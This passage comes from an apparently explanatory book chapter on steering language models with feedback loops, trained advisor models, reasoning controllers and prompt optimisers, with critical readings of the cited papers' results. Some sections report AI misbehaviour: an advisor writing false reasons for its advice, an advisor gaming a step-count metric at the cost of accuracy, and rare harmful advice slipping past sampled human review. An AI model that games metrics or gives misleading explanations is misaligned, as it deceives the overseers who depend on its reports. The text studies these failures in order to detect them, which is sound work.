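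Errors also remain at both ends of the scale. The next table gives the average distance, in grades, from the centre of the band, as a range across the models.

| Level | Band | After one prompt | After the loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6–8 | −3.2 to −1.7 | +0.66 to +1.02 |
| 2 | 8–10 | −3.2 to −1.7 | −0.23 to +0.19 |
| 3 | 10–12 | +5.5 to +6.7 | −0.23 to +0.19 |
| 4 | 12–14 | +8.6 to +11.6 | −0.23 to +0.19 |
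| 5 | 14–20 | +8.6 to +11.6 | +1.61 to +2.12 |

At Level 1, the average result for at least one model lies just outside the band. Zhou and colleagues note that this band is narrow, but the next three bands are just as narrow and have almost no remaining error. For Level 5, they suggest that the formulas are very sensitive to dense text and that an editor limited to replacements has few options.

The paper concludes from the single-prompt results that the task needs feedback, not a better prompt. The errors were regular, which partly contradicts this. Asking for Level 3 produced an average grade of about 17, the centre of the Level 5 band, so a fixed rule that requests Level 3 whenever the user wants Level 5 might have worked well without a loop. No such rule could have produced Level 3 itself, because requests for Level 2 came out at around grade 6 or 7 and no request produced a grade between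 10 and 12, so the loop is most useful for reaching grades in that gap.

### When exact feedback is not enough

A loop in code depends on the model making roughly the edit that the program requests. Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Exact Feedback Is Not Control*. They gave each of 19 models an accurate report of everything still wrong with its draft and allowed up to eight revisions. In one set of 480 tasks, the text needed an exact number of words and had to include a few specified words or phrases. The table shows the share of tasks that selected models had solved after a given number of revisions.

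| Model | First draft | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 5.2% | 32.4% | 63.0% | 96.0% | 99.6% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 7.3% | 42.4% | 71.8% | 90.6% | 99.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 3.5% | 12.5% | 25.8% | 56.5% | 79.4% |
| Qwen3.7 Plus | 2.9% | 8.4% | 13.4% | 26.3% | 43.0% |
| Qwen3 14B | 2.3% | 5.2% | 9.4% | 14.0% | 15.6% |

Even the two strongest models rarely hit an exact word count on the first attempt, but feedback raised their success rate to nearly 100%. Across this and two other sets of tasks, the average final success rate ranged from 17.4% for the weakest of the 19 models to 99.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Model size was a poor predictor of success, as the small Llama 3.1 8B did better than several much larger systems.

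The quality of the first drafts doesn't explain the differences. When Jiang and colleagues gave several models the same drafts written by Llama 3.1 8B, Llama corrected 76.2% of them and Qwen3 14B only 17.1%. Llama did even better with drafts by other models than with its own.

To see what goes wrong, the researchers held a draft fixed and varied the requested change in length. Some models cut too much, some added too little and some hardly changed the length. For requests ranging from cutting ten words to adding twenty, Qwen3 30B-A3B's median change in word count was zero.

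In 84.8% of the failed runs on exact length, the model got stuck and returned a draft identical to an earlier one. When Jiang and colleagues continued 144 failed runs from various models up to 32 revisions, only 12 succeeded. They also tried deleting the earlier conversation when a model began to repeat itself, leaving only the task, the current draft and the report. This made Llama 3.1 8B and GLM-4 9B much more likely to write something new, but final success on these stuck cases rose only to 21.7% and 8.3%. *Feedback Friction (2025)* had found similar resistance to correct feedback and ruled out several explanations, including the model's confidence, without finding the cause.

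A developer can at least have the program compare each draft with the earlier ones and stop when it finds a repeat. The Tampere loop is also partly protected because it discards harmful edits and switches between edit types, whereas Jiang and colleagues continued from whatever the model returned. Discarding harmful edits wouldn't help if the model kept returning the same text.

### Carrying feedback laws over to prompts

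Engineers have a standard rule for turning an error into a correction, called proportional-integral-derivative (PID) control. If e(t) is the error at time t, the correction is

u(t) = K_p e(t) + K_i ∫ e dt + K_d de/dt.

The first term responds to the current error. The second adds up past errors, so a small, persistent error eventually produces a large correction. The third responds to how fast the error is changing and damps overshoot. The constants K_p, K_i and K_d, called gains, set the strength of each term. On a long hill, a cruise control with only the first term would settle slightly below the set speed, because it needs some error to keep the throttle open. The second term removes this error.

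*Linear Feedback Control Systems for Iterative Prompt Optimization in Large Language Models* (Karn, 2025) proposes applying the same rule to prompts, with p(t+1) = p(t) + u(t), where p is the prompt and u is the correction. In its example, the code for a configurable chip should use 60% of each of the chip's resources. The first design uses 70% of one resource, so the error is −10. With K_p = 0.6, the next prompt asks for a reduction of 6%. The second design uses 65%, so the error is −5 and the prompt asks for a further reduction of 3%.

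Karn made up these outputs to illustrate the idea and ran no experiment. The example also leaves out most of the rule. His other gains are K_i = 0.1 and K_d = 0.05, so if each round counts as one unit of time and the errors are simply summed, the second correction should be

0.6 × (−5) + 0.1 × (−10 − 5) + 0.05 × (−5 + 10) = −4.25.

His figure of −3 is the proportional term alone.

The larger problem with p(t) + u(t) is that a number can't be added to a sentence. In the example, Karn gets around this by writing the number into the prompt as a request. The model may then cut 6%, 1% or nothing, and a request to "reduce by 12%" may not have twice the effect of "reduce by 6%".

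A numerical rule can still make sense when the error is a number and the model responds to it consistently. Suppose a draft has 140 words, the target is 100, and the model makes only half of any requested change. If the program requests the exact cut needed each time, the excess falls from 40 words to 20, then 10, then 5. A program that corrects for the model's behavior can request a cut of 80 words and reach the target in one step. A model that doesn't respond to small requests, like Qwen3 30B-A3B, needs something like the integral term, which would raise the request each round until the model responds. Jiang and colleagues always reported the true gap, so their results don't show whether exaggerated requests would work.

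The program can't do this arithmetic on an error such as "too pompous". It can't halve the complaint, add it to last round's or compute how fast it is changing. It also can't tune a gain, and the usual mathematical tests of whether a loop will settle no longer apply. It can only choose between a few kinds of edit, as in the Tampere loop, or have a second model write the correction.

The PID idea has had more practical use in deciding when to change a prompt. Xu (2026), in *PID-Gated Continual Prompt Adaptation Under Noisy Feedback*, studied standing instructions that a model rewrites as a task changes, with some of the feedback being false. His proportional rule calls for a rewrite after every reported error. The integral rule keeps a running total,

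A(t) = 0.9 × A(t−1) + e(t),

and calls for a rewrite when A reaches 1.5. If each error counts as 1, a single false report is never enough, but two errors at most six steps apart are. The derivative rule restores the old prompt if errors become more frequent after a rewrite.

In one toy task, a hidden rule assigned colours to odd and even numbers and reversed three times in 120 steps, while 10% of the feedback was wrong. With Qwen3-14B, the proportional rule reached 90.2% accuracy with about 20 prompt rewrites. The integral rule, which waits for a second error before rewriting, was almost as accurate, at 89.7%, with only 10 rewrites. These figures are averages of only five runs.

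Xu also reports that the integral rule needs about a third as many model calls as TextGrad, an established method that rewrites prompts using written criticism. But TextGrad makes three calls for each rewrite. In a number-guessing task it used 105 calls, or about 35 rewrites, while the integral rule used 39 calls. The saving comes from making fewer calls per rewrite, not from better timing. The original PID rule determines how large each correction should be, but Xu leaves the question of how much to change the prompt in each rewrite to future work.

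### Controlling each turn of a conversation

In a conversation, the target can change with every reply. A language tutor may want a simple answer now and a harder one two turns later, and the earlier turns may pull the model towards the wrong style. *Retcon* (Kogan, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) describes a method from Google that uses measurements of the earlier turns to control the next one.

Before each reply, a program measures the difficulty of the turns so far and rewrites the conversation history. It inserts an instruction before each earlier reply, asking for that reply's measured level, and then adds the real instruction for the next reply. If the program had asked for level A2 and the model had answered at B1, the rewritten history would show a request for B1. Each past reply becomes an example of an instruction followed correctly, which teaches the model the scale. The method is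 named after "retroactive continuity", the practice of changing a series' backstory after the fact.

Kogan and colleagues tested it on the six levels of the Common European Framework of Reference for Languages, from A1 for beginners to C2 for experts. They wrote 20 conversations of 20 turns each, and used ten as a source of examples and ten for testing. For each condition, they requested a reply at every level at every point in the test conversations, and did this twice, for 2,520 replies in total. A separate neural network measured the difficulty of the replies. The table gives the mean squared error and its square root, which roughly indicates the size of a typical miss.

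| Prompt | Mean squared error | Square root, in levels |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction only | 1.621 | 1.27 |
| Retcon without example conversations | 0.821 | 0.91 |
| Ordinary examples, best result | 0.659 | 0.81 |
| Retcon with example conversations, best result | 0.544 | 0.74 |

Retcon roughly halved the squared error even without any prepared examples, because the current conversation supplied them. With 100 ordinary examples the error was 0.70, but with a similar number of labelled turns Retcon's error was 0.56, so the number of examples does not fully explain the improvement. Kogan and colleagues suggest that placing the examples close together and near the final instruction also helps.

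The test used one model, Gemini Pro 1.1, which is long out of date, and one task in English. As in the Tampere study, the same readout both guided the model and scored the results. The earlier turns were fixed texts written by people, so the test didn't cover recovery from the model's own mistakes. The experiment supports labelling past turns to teach a scale, but it doesn't show that errors shrink over a live conversation. Retcon also sends the reply without measuring it first. A developer could add an acceptance test and retry replies that fail, but this would slow the answer.

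### Checking by code and checking by model

*When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes? (2024)*, a survey, found no convincing case in which prompting a model to criticise its own answers worked across general tasks. Correction did work where reliable feedback came from outside the model. More recent systems still attempt self-correction, which is simpler because nobody has to write a test. *CyberCorrect (2026)* treats it as a control loop and looks for errors by checking whether repeated answers agree, the model's stated confidence, and whether its reasoning is coherent. A model that is consistently and confidently wrong could pass at least the first two checks.

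Models are especially poor at checking the requirements that code handles best. In *Neuro-Symbolic Verification on Instruction Following of LLMs*, Su, Xu and colleagues (2026) collected 820 texts with instructions that mixed countable requirements, such as length and keywords, with requirements on topic and tone. Of these texts, 429 broke at least one requirement. GPT-4.1, as the judge, wrongly passed 347 of the 429, or about four in five. It tended to estimate word counts instead of counting the words.

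Su and colleagues then had the same model write a small program for each countable requirement and judge only topic and tone itself. This version wrongly passed 23 texts, in every case because the model had altered the text while copying it into the program. The surrounding software can prevent this by giving the program the text directly. A more careful prompt for the judge also reduced the number of texts wrongly passed, to 41, but raised the number of good texts wrongly rejected from 2 to 173.

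The method needs a model that can write suitable checks. GPT-4o-mini, a small model, did worse with this method than when it judged texts directly, partly because it tried to test a text's topic by searching for a keyword. For topic, tone and similar requirements, a model judge may be the best option. *Deconstructing Instruction-Following (2026)* used GPT-4o-mini to judge requirements on meaning and business or legal content, and reports an agreement of 0.82 with human annotators.

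An outside check can also give the model more useful feedback. Su and colleagues took nine instructions that GPT-4.1 had failed to follow and told it which requirement it had broken and how. It corrected all nine in fewer than five attempts. When they told it only that it had failed, three of the nine were still wrong after 15 attempts. Nine cases is a small sample, but *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect (2026)* also found that outside feedback helped in a larger test. A large model fixed 70% of faulty answers without outside feedback and 89% with it, and a small model went from 26% to 53%.

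Code also reaches the same decision every time it sees the same text, so a developer can replay a decision from the log. For the same reason, a bug repeats without any sign of trouble. An audit in *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once (2026)* found that a checking program read the first answer marker in a response instead of the last. Whenever a model quoted its instructions before answering, the program checked the wrong passage, and the error affected at least 7,581 scored results. The researchers found it by rechecking a sample of texts that had only just failed, first with another model and then by hand.

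## Training a model to write prompts for another model

Code can report that a draft is 40 words too long, but it can't advise a model on how to work out a particular person's tax. A second language model can write such advice, but the advice may make the answer worse. Researchers therefore train the second model on the results its advice produces. The trained model is an advisor, a controller that writes a new prompt for each input.

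In *How to Train Your Advisor*, Asawa, Zhu and colleagues (2026) describe a general method for training one model, the advisor, to write prompts for another. Their advisors are small open models, such as Qwen2.5 7B, and most of the models they control are commercial ones whose weights outsiders can't change.

### The training loop

Each round of training has five steps:

1. The advisor reads the input, such as a person's tax details, and writes a few sentences of advice.
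2. The program adds the advice to the input and sends both to the controlled model.
3. The controlled model answers.
4. A scoring function turns the answer into a number, for example 1 if the tax is correct and 0 if it isn't.
5. The program uses the score to update only the advisor's weights.

This is reinforcement learning, or training by trial and reward. Nobody has to write examples of good advice, because the scores show which advice works. Unlike the gradient-guided searches for short prompts, the program needs only the controlled model's answers.

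Two earlier systems, *Directional Stimulus Prompting* (2023) and *Matryoshka Pilot* (2025), also trained a small model to steer a large one. Asawa and colleagues note that both needed expert-labelled examples for a first stage of training and restricted what the small model could write, such as a list of keywords for summaries. In *EXECTUNE* (2026), Lingam, Golatkar and colleagues describe Matryoshka Pilot as a guide that splits a complex task into subtasks over several turns.

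### Learning from a group of scores

A score of 0.6 may be excellent for a hard question and poor for an easy one. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), the training method in all the advisor experiments below, deals with this by comparing several pieces of advice for the same question. Suppose the advisor writes four, and the resulting answers get these invented scores:

| Advice | Score | Score minus the average of 0.5 |
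|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | +0.4 |
| B | 0.6 | +0.1 |
| C | 0.4 | −0.1 |
| D | 0.1 | −0.4 |

If Rᵢ is the score for advice i and R̄ is the group average, the advantage of that advice is Aᵢ = Rᵢ − R̄. The program changes the advisor's weights slightly in the direction that increases the sum of

Aᵢ × log P(advice i | question).

This makes advice like A more likely and advice like D less likely, with much smaller changes for B and C. If B's group had averaged 0.8, its score of 0.6 would have made it less likely.

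GRPO usually also divides each advantage by the standard deviation of the group's scores, which is 0.29 here. *Agentic Chain-of-Thought Steering for Efficient and Controllable LLM Reasoning* (Xia, Xie and colleagues, 2026) omits this step because it introduces biases related to length and difficulty.

When all the scores in a group are equal, every advantage is zero and the advisor learns nothing from that question. Asawa and colleagues therefore removed programming problems that the controlled model had failed to solve in five unaided attempts, since it would probably fail them whatever the advice.

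The scores are also noisy, because a model that samples its output can fail by chance even when the advice is good. Averaging several answers to the same advice would reduce the noise, but it would multiply the calls to the controlled model, which the team found too expensive. Even without averaging, 200 examples, 20 passes through the data and groups of eight require 32,000 calls. The team estimated that this would cost thousands of dollars with a frontier model, so they trained advisors with cheaper models and then used those advisors with stronger ones.

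### Advice before, after or during the work

In the simplest design, the advisor writes its advice and then the controlled model answers. This needs only one call to the controlled model. It is still open-loop control, because the advisor sees the input but not the controlled model's output.

In the three-step design, the controlled model makes a first attempt, the advisor comments on it, and the model revises its answer. Finding a mistake in an existing attempt is often easier than foreseeing one, and Asawa and colleagues found that the advisor learned better this way on tax questions. The design doubles the number of calls to the controlled model at run time, but a training program can store the first attempts and reuse them.

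On longer tasks, the advisor can give advice several times. In a software repair test, it wrote new advice after every five actions by the controlled model, using a record of the latest actions and their results. Longer intervals save money but give the advisor less influence. Another version let the controlled model decide when to ask for help. This is in theory the most efficient arrangement, but frontier models rarely asked.

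### What trained advisors achieved

The table shows results for three tasks with the models used in training. The tax figures are the share of correct answers. The translation scores measure how closely the characters match a reference translation, on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Task and controlled model | Alone | Untrained advisor | Trained advisor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tax, GPT-4.1 mini | 64.8% | 52.0% | 76.8% |
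| Translation, GPT-4o mini | 33.1 | 33.2 | 45.8 |
| Software repair, Gemini 2.5 Flash: problems solved | 61.2% | 52.6% | 61.2% |
| Software repair, Gemini 2.5 Flash: average steps | 19.1 | 13.7 | 14.4 |

GEPA, a static prompt optimiser that Asawa and colleagues used for comparison, scored 58.4% on the tax task and 33.0 on translation. The next table shows the results when they gave the trained advisors to stronger models without further training.

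| Task and stronger model | Alone | With the same advisor |
|---|---|---|
| Tax, GPT-5.2 | 67.2% | 85.6% |
| Translation, GPT-5 | 46.2 | 47.8 |
| Software repair, Gemini 3 Pro: average steps | 31.7 | 26.3 |

The test sets are small, with 25 tax questions, 50 translations and 49 software problems. GPT-4.1 mini's gain of 12 points on tax equals three questions. All the tax percentages are multiples of 1/125, which suggests that the team ran each question five times. Repeated runs reduce random variation in the answers but don't show how the advisor would do on other tax questions. The 25 questions also came from the easiest level of the benchmark.

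The translations were into English from Kalamang, a language with very little written material. The advisor helped GPT-4o mini far more than GPT-5, which was already close to the human expert's score of 51.6. Asawa and colleagues suggest that GPT-5 already had most of the knowledge the advisor could supply. For the same reason, an advisor they trained on mathematics problems gave GPT-4o mini no significant improvement.

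The software problems all came from a single Python library. A failed repair scored zero, and a successful one scored

0.5 + 0.5 × (40 − steps) / 40.

A repair in 20 steps therefore scored 0.75 and one in 10 steps scored 0.875. A failed repair always scored lower than a successful one, however quickly it ended, so the advisor gained nothing by making the model give up early.

According to the paper's abstract, the advisor reduced Gemini 3 Pro's steps by 24.6%, but the drop from 31.7 to 26.3 is only 17%. The 24.6% figure matches the drop for Gemini 2.5 Flash, which went from 19.1 steps to 14.4.

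Advisors did best at learning personal preferences. In one test, each of five named users wanted reviews of a certain length, between 10 and 1,000 words. Neither model received this information, so the advisor had to work it out from the scores:

score = 1 / (1 + |actual length − preferred length| / preferred length).

After training, the average score was 0.94, which corresponds to a length about 6% off the target. In three such tests with GPT-5 as the controlled model, the advisors raised the average score from 40–60% of the maximum to 85–100%.

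In a version with 100 users, GPT-4o mini scored 0.62 alone, 0.63 with a fixed prompt that listed everyone's preference, and 0.85 with the advisor. The model evidently made little use of the list. Once the preferences are known, ordinary code could look up the user's name and insert only that user's preference into the prompt, but Asawa and colleagues did not test this.

Advisors are most useful when nobody can train the controlled model. Training an open model directly on the translation task raised its score from 31.2 to 42.4. Training an advisor for it instead raised the score to 39.0, about 70% of that gain.

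### When advice makes the answer worse

With an untrained advisor, GPT-4.1 mini's accuracy on the tax questions fell from 64.8% to 52.0% in the three-step design, where the model attempts each question before it sees any advice. If its first attempts were as accurate as its unaided answers, it must have replaced a correct answer with a wrong one in at least 12.8% of cases. The first attempt gave little of the protection against harmful advice that Asawa and colleagues argue it provides.

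In the software test, the untrained advisor was told that efficiency was the goal, and its advice reduced the number of steps, but the share of problems solved also fell by almost nine percentage points. Anyone who measured only steps would have rated this advisor above the trained one.

Irrelevant advice seems less dangerous. Advisors trained for other purposes, such as controlling review length, did not reduce GPT-4o mini's accuracy on mathematics problems. But advice about length is easy to ignore when solving an equation, so this result is weak evidence about the effect of confident but wrong mathematical advice.

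A score for the final answer also hides some of the harm. It is zero if the model would have failed anyway, and also zero if the advice turned a correct answer into a wrong one. Lingam and colleagues, at Amazon Web Services, changed the score to distinguish between these cases:

score = V × (R + β + γJ − κ × max(0, R₀ − R)).

- V is 1 if the advice has the required format and 0 otherwise.
- R is the score of the answer with the advice, and R₀ is the score without it.
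- J is another model's rating of the advice, from 0 to 1. It is 0 if the advice gives away the final answer.
- β, γ and κ are constants that set the weight of each part.

For example, let β = 0.1, γ = 0.2, κ = 0.5 and J = 0.8.

| Answer without advice | Answer with advice | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | Correct | 1.26 |
| Wrong | Correct | 1.26 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 0.26 |
| Correct | Wrong | −0.24 |

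GRPO compares pieces of advice only within the same question, so the penalty matters only for questions that the controlled model can already answer. For those questions, the penalty widens the reward gap between helpful and harmful advice from 1 to 1.5.

### Advice that the controlled model can follow

Advice can be correct and still fail because the controlled model can't carry it out. Lingam and colleagues define the executability of advice as the probability that the controlled model can carry it out. Their method, ExecTune, trains the advisor model to write executable advice before reinforcement learning begins. A strong model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, receives a problem with its solution and writes a strategy. The weaker controlled model then tries to solve the problem with that strategy. If it fails, the strong model revises the strategy and the controlled model tries again. The advisor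 learns to imitate the strategies that worked.

A theorem in the paper connects executability to performance. For a single question scored 0 or 1, it implies that

success rate of the strong model − success rate of the pair ≤ 2(1 − α),

where α is the average executability of the advisor's strategies. If α is 0.9, the pair can be at most 20 percentage points behind. But the proof assumes that whenever the controlled model carries out a strategy successfully, it behaves exactly as the strong model would. This assumption does most of the work, and real models may not satisfy it.

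The experiments used Qwen3-1.7B as the advisor. The controlled model was Claude 3.5 Haiku for GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and Claude 3 Haiku for two sets of programming problems. All the Claude models in the table are now old.

| System | GSM8K | KodCode | HumanEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Controlled model alone | 70.89% | 68.69% | 73.17% |
| With untrained advisor | 73.46% | 72.56% | 79.27% |
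| After imitation only | 81.05% | 76.73% | 84.15% |
| After training by the method of Asawa and colleagues | 84.61% | 79.29% | 79.88% |
| After ExecTune | 93.56% | 84.00% | 91.46% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet alone | 90.90% | 83.33% | 84.15% |

ExecTune beats the older method by 8.95, 4.71 and 11.58 points on the three sets. None of these margins matches the improvement of "up to 9.2%" in the paper's abstract. The KodCode test has about 200 problems, so ExecTune's lead over Claude 3.5 Sonnet there is one or two problems.

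The ExecTune experiments do not separate the effects of the penalty for harmful advice, the format rule, the model's rating and the initial imitation, so it is unclear which of these produced the gains. Before training, the small advisor solved 73.39% of the GSM8K mathematics problems by itself, more than the model it was advising. The rating discourages it from giving the final answer, but its advice could still contain much of the calculation. Lingam and colleagues report the advisor's own accuracy only before training, so some of the improvement may come from the advisor having learned to solve the problems. This is less of a concern for programming, where the untrained advisor was weaker than the controlled model.

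### Training a model to find one good prompt

The same kind of training can produce a fixed prompt. Sayana, Todi and Jash (2026), in *Prompting Policies for Multi-step Reasoning and Tool-Use in Black-box LLMs*, trained Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite to write instructions for the larger Gemini 2.5 Flash. They scored each prompt on a batch of examples from a task and selected the best prompts at the end of training. The framework also allows a different prompt for each example, but the experiments mostly used it to find one good prompt per task, which is closer to how a static prompt optimiser is used than an advisor.

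They tested the prompts on tau-bench, where a model has to complete customer-service requests by calling a shop's or airline's software in the right order. A request counts as completed only if the database ends in the correct state.

| Domain | Original prompt | GEPA | Trained prompt writer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retail | 73.91% | 82.60% | 91.30% |
| Airline | 65.27% | 79.16% | 83.33% |

The successful prompts broke the work into strict sequences of steps and required the model to check facts with a tool call before acting. The retail percentages correspond to 17, 19 and 21 tasks out of 23, so the lead over GEPA may be as small as two tasks. The test was also simpler than the original benchmark, in which a second model plays a customer who reveals details during a conversation. Here the first message contained everything the controlled model needed.

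In separate reasoning tests, Sayana and colleagues gave the prompt writer its earlier prompts and written criticism of their results. Unlike a score, criticism can explain why a prompt failed. Providing both reduced the training needed from 195 steps to 102 and raised accuracy from 88.68% to 91.25% on a task about finding mistakes in reasoning over nested brackets.

The bracket prompt helped Gemini 2.5 Flash, the model used in training, much more than the larger Gemini 2.5 Pro. It raised Flash from 63% to 91% but Pro only from 72.5% to 80%, so Pro did worse than Flash with the same prompt.

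### Steering a model while it reasons

Reasoning models write out long working before they answer, and they often continue after finding the solution. Xia and colleagues trained a controller to steer this working one paragraph at a time:

1. The controller reads the question and the number of tokens allowed.
2. It picks one of seven strategies: understand, plan, execute, explore, check, summarise or conclude. It also writes a short opening phrase to match, such as "Wait, let me verify" for a check.
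3. The program adds the phrase to the controlled model's unfinished working, and the model continues from there to the end of the paragraph.
4. The controller reads the new paragraph and the percentage of the budget that remains, then chooses again. The working ends when the controller chooses to conclude or the model stops by itself.

This is closed-loop control within a single answer. The control prompt is a few words long, but it can affect a whole paragraph because a model tends to continue text the way it began. A paragraph that opens with a promise to check something will probably contain a check.

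The controller, a Qwen model with four billion parameters, first learned from the working of DeepSeek-R1, an open reasoning model. Another model had labelled each paragraph of 5,768 solutions with its strategy and opening phrase. Reinforcement learning then used this score, apart from a small tolerance near the budget limit:

- correct answer: 1 − 0.5 × share of the budget overspent
- wrong answer: −0.5 × share of the budget overspent or left unused

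A correct answer that uses 120% of the budget scores 0.9, and a wrong answer that uses 40% of it scores −0.3. The penalty for unused budget keeps the controller from saving tokens by giving up on hard questions. When Xia and colleagues removed this penalty, the controller stopped after about 5,800 tokens even with a budget of 12,497, and accuracy on a mathematics competition fell from 58% to 42%.

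The table compares two reasoning models with and without the controller. MATH-500 and AIME 2024 are sets of mathematics problems, and GPQA Diamond contains difficult science questions. The token counts include the controller's output.

| Controlled model and test | Accuracy alone | Accuracy with controller | Tokens alone | Tokens with controller |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill 7B, MATH-500 | 92.6% | 85.2% | 4,339 | 1,866 |
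| DeepSeek-R1-Distill 7B, AIME 2024 | 51.3% | 60.0% | 13,031 | 8,200 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill 7B, GPQA Diamond | 38.9% | 46.8% | 8,422 | 4,404 |
| Qwen3-8B, MATH-500 | 97.2% | 95.2% | 5,474 | 3,448 |
| Qwen3-8B, AIME 2024 | 76.0% | 73.3% | 14,880 | 11,198 |
| Qwen3-8B, GPQA Diamond | 58.8% | 58.6% | 9,654 | 6,615 |

The controller saved tokens in every case, but it improved accuracy only for the weaker model, and even then not on the easiest test. Accuracy also depended heavily on the budget. On AIME, the 7B model's accuracy was 29.3%, 42.7%, 51.3%, 60.0% and 58.0% at five increasing budgets, and the table above contains the best of these. A user would have to choose a budget without knowing the answers, so the gain in practice could be smaller.

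More steering can also hurt a weak model. With a model of 1.5 billion parameters, accuracy on two tests fell slightly at very large budgets. On GPQA, the share of the controller's instructions that were "explore" rose from 25% to 42% as the budget tripled, and Xia and colleagues concluded that the model couldn't follow that many changes of approach coherently. The controller is larger than this model, so using it reduced the two models' combined computation by only about 1%, compared with about 26% for the 7B and 8B models.

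The method requires inserting text into a model's reasoning before it finishes. This is easy with open models, but a commercial provider may not allow it. The tests covered only models with up to eight billion parameters, so the method's value for frontier models is unknown.

### Choosing a correction during a dialogue

A trained controller can choose from ready-made prompt changes instead of writing advice. In *SafeCtrl-RL*, Orme, Yu and Tan (2026) trained a small neural network to choose between 11 ways of changing a system prompt after an unsafe or poor reply. One adds the record of earlier attempts, another adds a summary, and others contrast good attempts with bad ones. The network bases its choice on 36 numbers, including recent scores, the type of harm and how well each method has worked so far. The controlled model then tries again until its reply passes or it runs out of attempts.

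Gemini 2.0 Flash rates each reply for quality, q, and safety, s, both from 0 to 1. The score is

r = q⁶ × s⁴,

and during training it is zero if any critical safety rating is too low. The high powers greatly magnify small differences. A reply rated 0.89 on both scales gets about 0.31, while one rated 0.98 on both gets about 0.82.

Orme and colleagues tested the system on four small models, using 600 prompts across 12 categories of harm. Most of the models had weak safety training, and two were deliberately uncensored. The average score was 0.305 with no controller and 0.818 with the trained one. But always using the best of the 11 methods, which simply adds the earlier attempts, scored 0.807. On two of the four models, some fixed methods did better than the trained controller.

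Most of the improvement therefore came from checking the reply and trying again, as in the loops written in code. Training did reduce the average number of attempts to 3.7, compared with 4.5 to 5.2 for most of the fixed methods. *Choosing between a fixed prompt, a controller and other means* describes another comparison in which fixed prompts did as well as adaptive ones.

The ratings that guided the controller were also the final grades, so, as with the Tampere loop, a high average rating doesn't show that people would agree with it.

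Orme and colleagues also report that part of the improvement remained after they removed the controller, and they call the method a form of "behavioural unlearning". In that test, the prompt still contained the user's question, the model's own best reply, and an instruction to maintain the same standard. The model's weights never changed, so it didn't unlearn anything. Even with that reply in the prompt, the average score for one of the uncensored models fell from 0.910 to 0.676.

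### Checking a controller by reading its advice

Most advisors write ordinary English, so an operator can store the advice and read it later. Reading it is sometimes enough to find a problem, as when Xia and colleagues traced the weak model's errors to the growing number of "explore" instructions. Simple advice in English is also easy to judge. For one software problem, Asawa and colleagues' advisor wrote a long plan before training, including a guess at the faulty code. After training, it gave a single command to search the files for a certain word, which an engineer could check at a glance.

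The team also takes the advisors' success with new models as evidence that the advice is interpretable. This evidence is weak because the garbled prompts that Melamed and colleagues found in 2023 also worked on other models. The printed samples of advice are better evidence, but the team did not test whether people could use such advice to predict what the controlled model would do.

Readable advice can also include false reasons. One of the five users in the review test, Matei, wanted ten-word reviews. Before training, the advisor wrote that Matei preferred detailed analysis and recommended 500 to 600 words. After training, it correctly recommended 8 to 10. For Alex, who wanted 1,000 words, the trained advisor recommended the right length but still wrote that he liked detailed analysis, which was not part of the hidden preference. The score depended only on length, so the false explanation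 did not lower it.

ExecTune produced a similar error. In one sample, the advisor described what "the gold solution" to a programming problem does, although its input apparently contained only the problem. The strong model that wrote the advisor's training examples had seen the solutions, so the advisor probably copied the phrase from those examples. Anyone checking the advice could easily mistake the description for a fact about the reference answer.

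A person may understand what the advice requests but be unable to judge its effect without knowing how the controlled model responds to it. For example, if a model always writes too much, an advisor can learn to request fewer words than the user wants. Asawa and colleagues found that their length advice worked less well with GPT-5 because it was tailored to GPT-4o mini.

An operator can review a fixed prompt once before using it, but an advisor writes new text for every input. Nobody can read all of it in a busy service, and a small sample could easily miss advice that is harmful only in rare cases. This risk matters most if the person who trained the advisor intended the harm. The operator can check more directly by running the controlled model with and without the advice on some inputs and comparing the answers, as ExecTune does during training. This requires extra calls, but it can detect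 harmful advice even when the wording looks reasonable.

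## Choosing between a fixed prompt, a controller and other means

A controller adds cost and uncertainty for as long as it runs, so it makes sense to find out first how well a good fixed prompt works. Many of the loops and advisors described so far were compared with a manually written prompt, which an automatic search can often improve.

### How a static prompt optimiser revises a prompt

Most current static prompt optimisers work with ordinary language. A language model proposes new versions of a prompt, and a program tests them on example tasks and keeps the best. OPRO, published in 2024, was an early method that used a language model as the optimiser in this way. Agrawal, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *GEPA*, describe a method in which the model also reads a record of what went wrong. One cycle has five steps:

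1. Pick a prompt from a pool of candidates, which at first holds only the original.
2. Run it on a small batch of training tasks. Record the reasoning, outputs, scores and any written feedback, such as an error message.
3. Show this record to a language model and ask it to revise the prompt.
4. Test the revised prompt on the same batch, and discard it if it does no better.
5. Otherwise, test it on a separate validation set and add it to the pool.

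When the budget of runs is used up, the program returns the prompt with the best average validation score.

Suppose a company wants to sort customer messages and starts with the prompt "Sort the message into billing, delivery or account." In a batch of three messages, two customers want their money back for lost parcels. The controlled model answers "billing" for both, but the correct answer is "delivery" because the delivery team handles refunds for lost parcels. The feedback includes this rule, which a score of one out of three would not have revealed. The revising model then adds the sentence "If a parcel is lost or damaged, choose delivery, even if the customer asks for a refund." The score on the batch rises from one to three, so the new prompt goes on to the validation set.

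Choosing which prompt to revise next also matters. The table shows an invented pool of three prompts and their results on four validation messages, where 1 means a correct answer.

| Message | Prompt A | Prompt B | Prompt C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

GEPA drops A from the selection because B does at least as well on every message and better on two. B has the top score on three messages and C on two, so GEPA picks B with probability 3/5 and C with probability 2/5. An optimiser that always revised the best prompt would never revise C, the only prompt that handles message 4. On four tasks with Qwen3 8B, an open model, GEPA's rule raised the average score by 12.4 points, compared with 6.1 for always revising the best prompt.

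The resulting prompts are long but readable. One system answers questions by searching for documents twice. GEPA expanded its instruction for the second search from nine words to a page of advice on finding what the first search missed. For example, if the first document gives the population of a small parish and the question is about the wider region, the prompt tells the model to search for the region.

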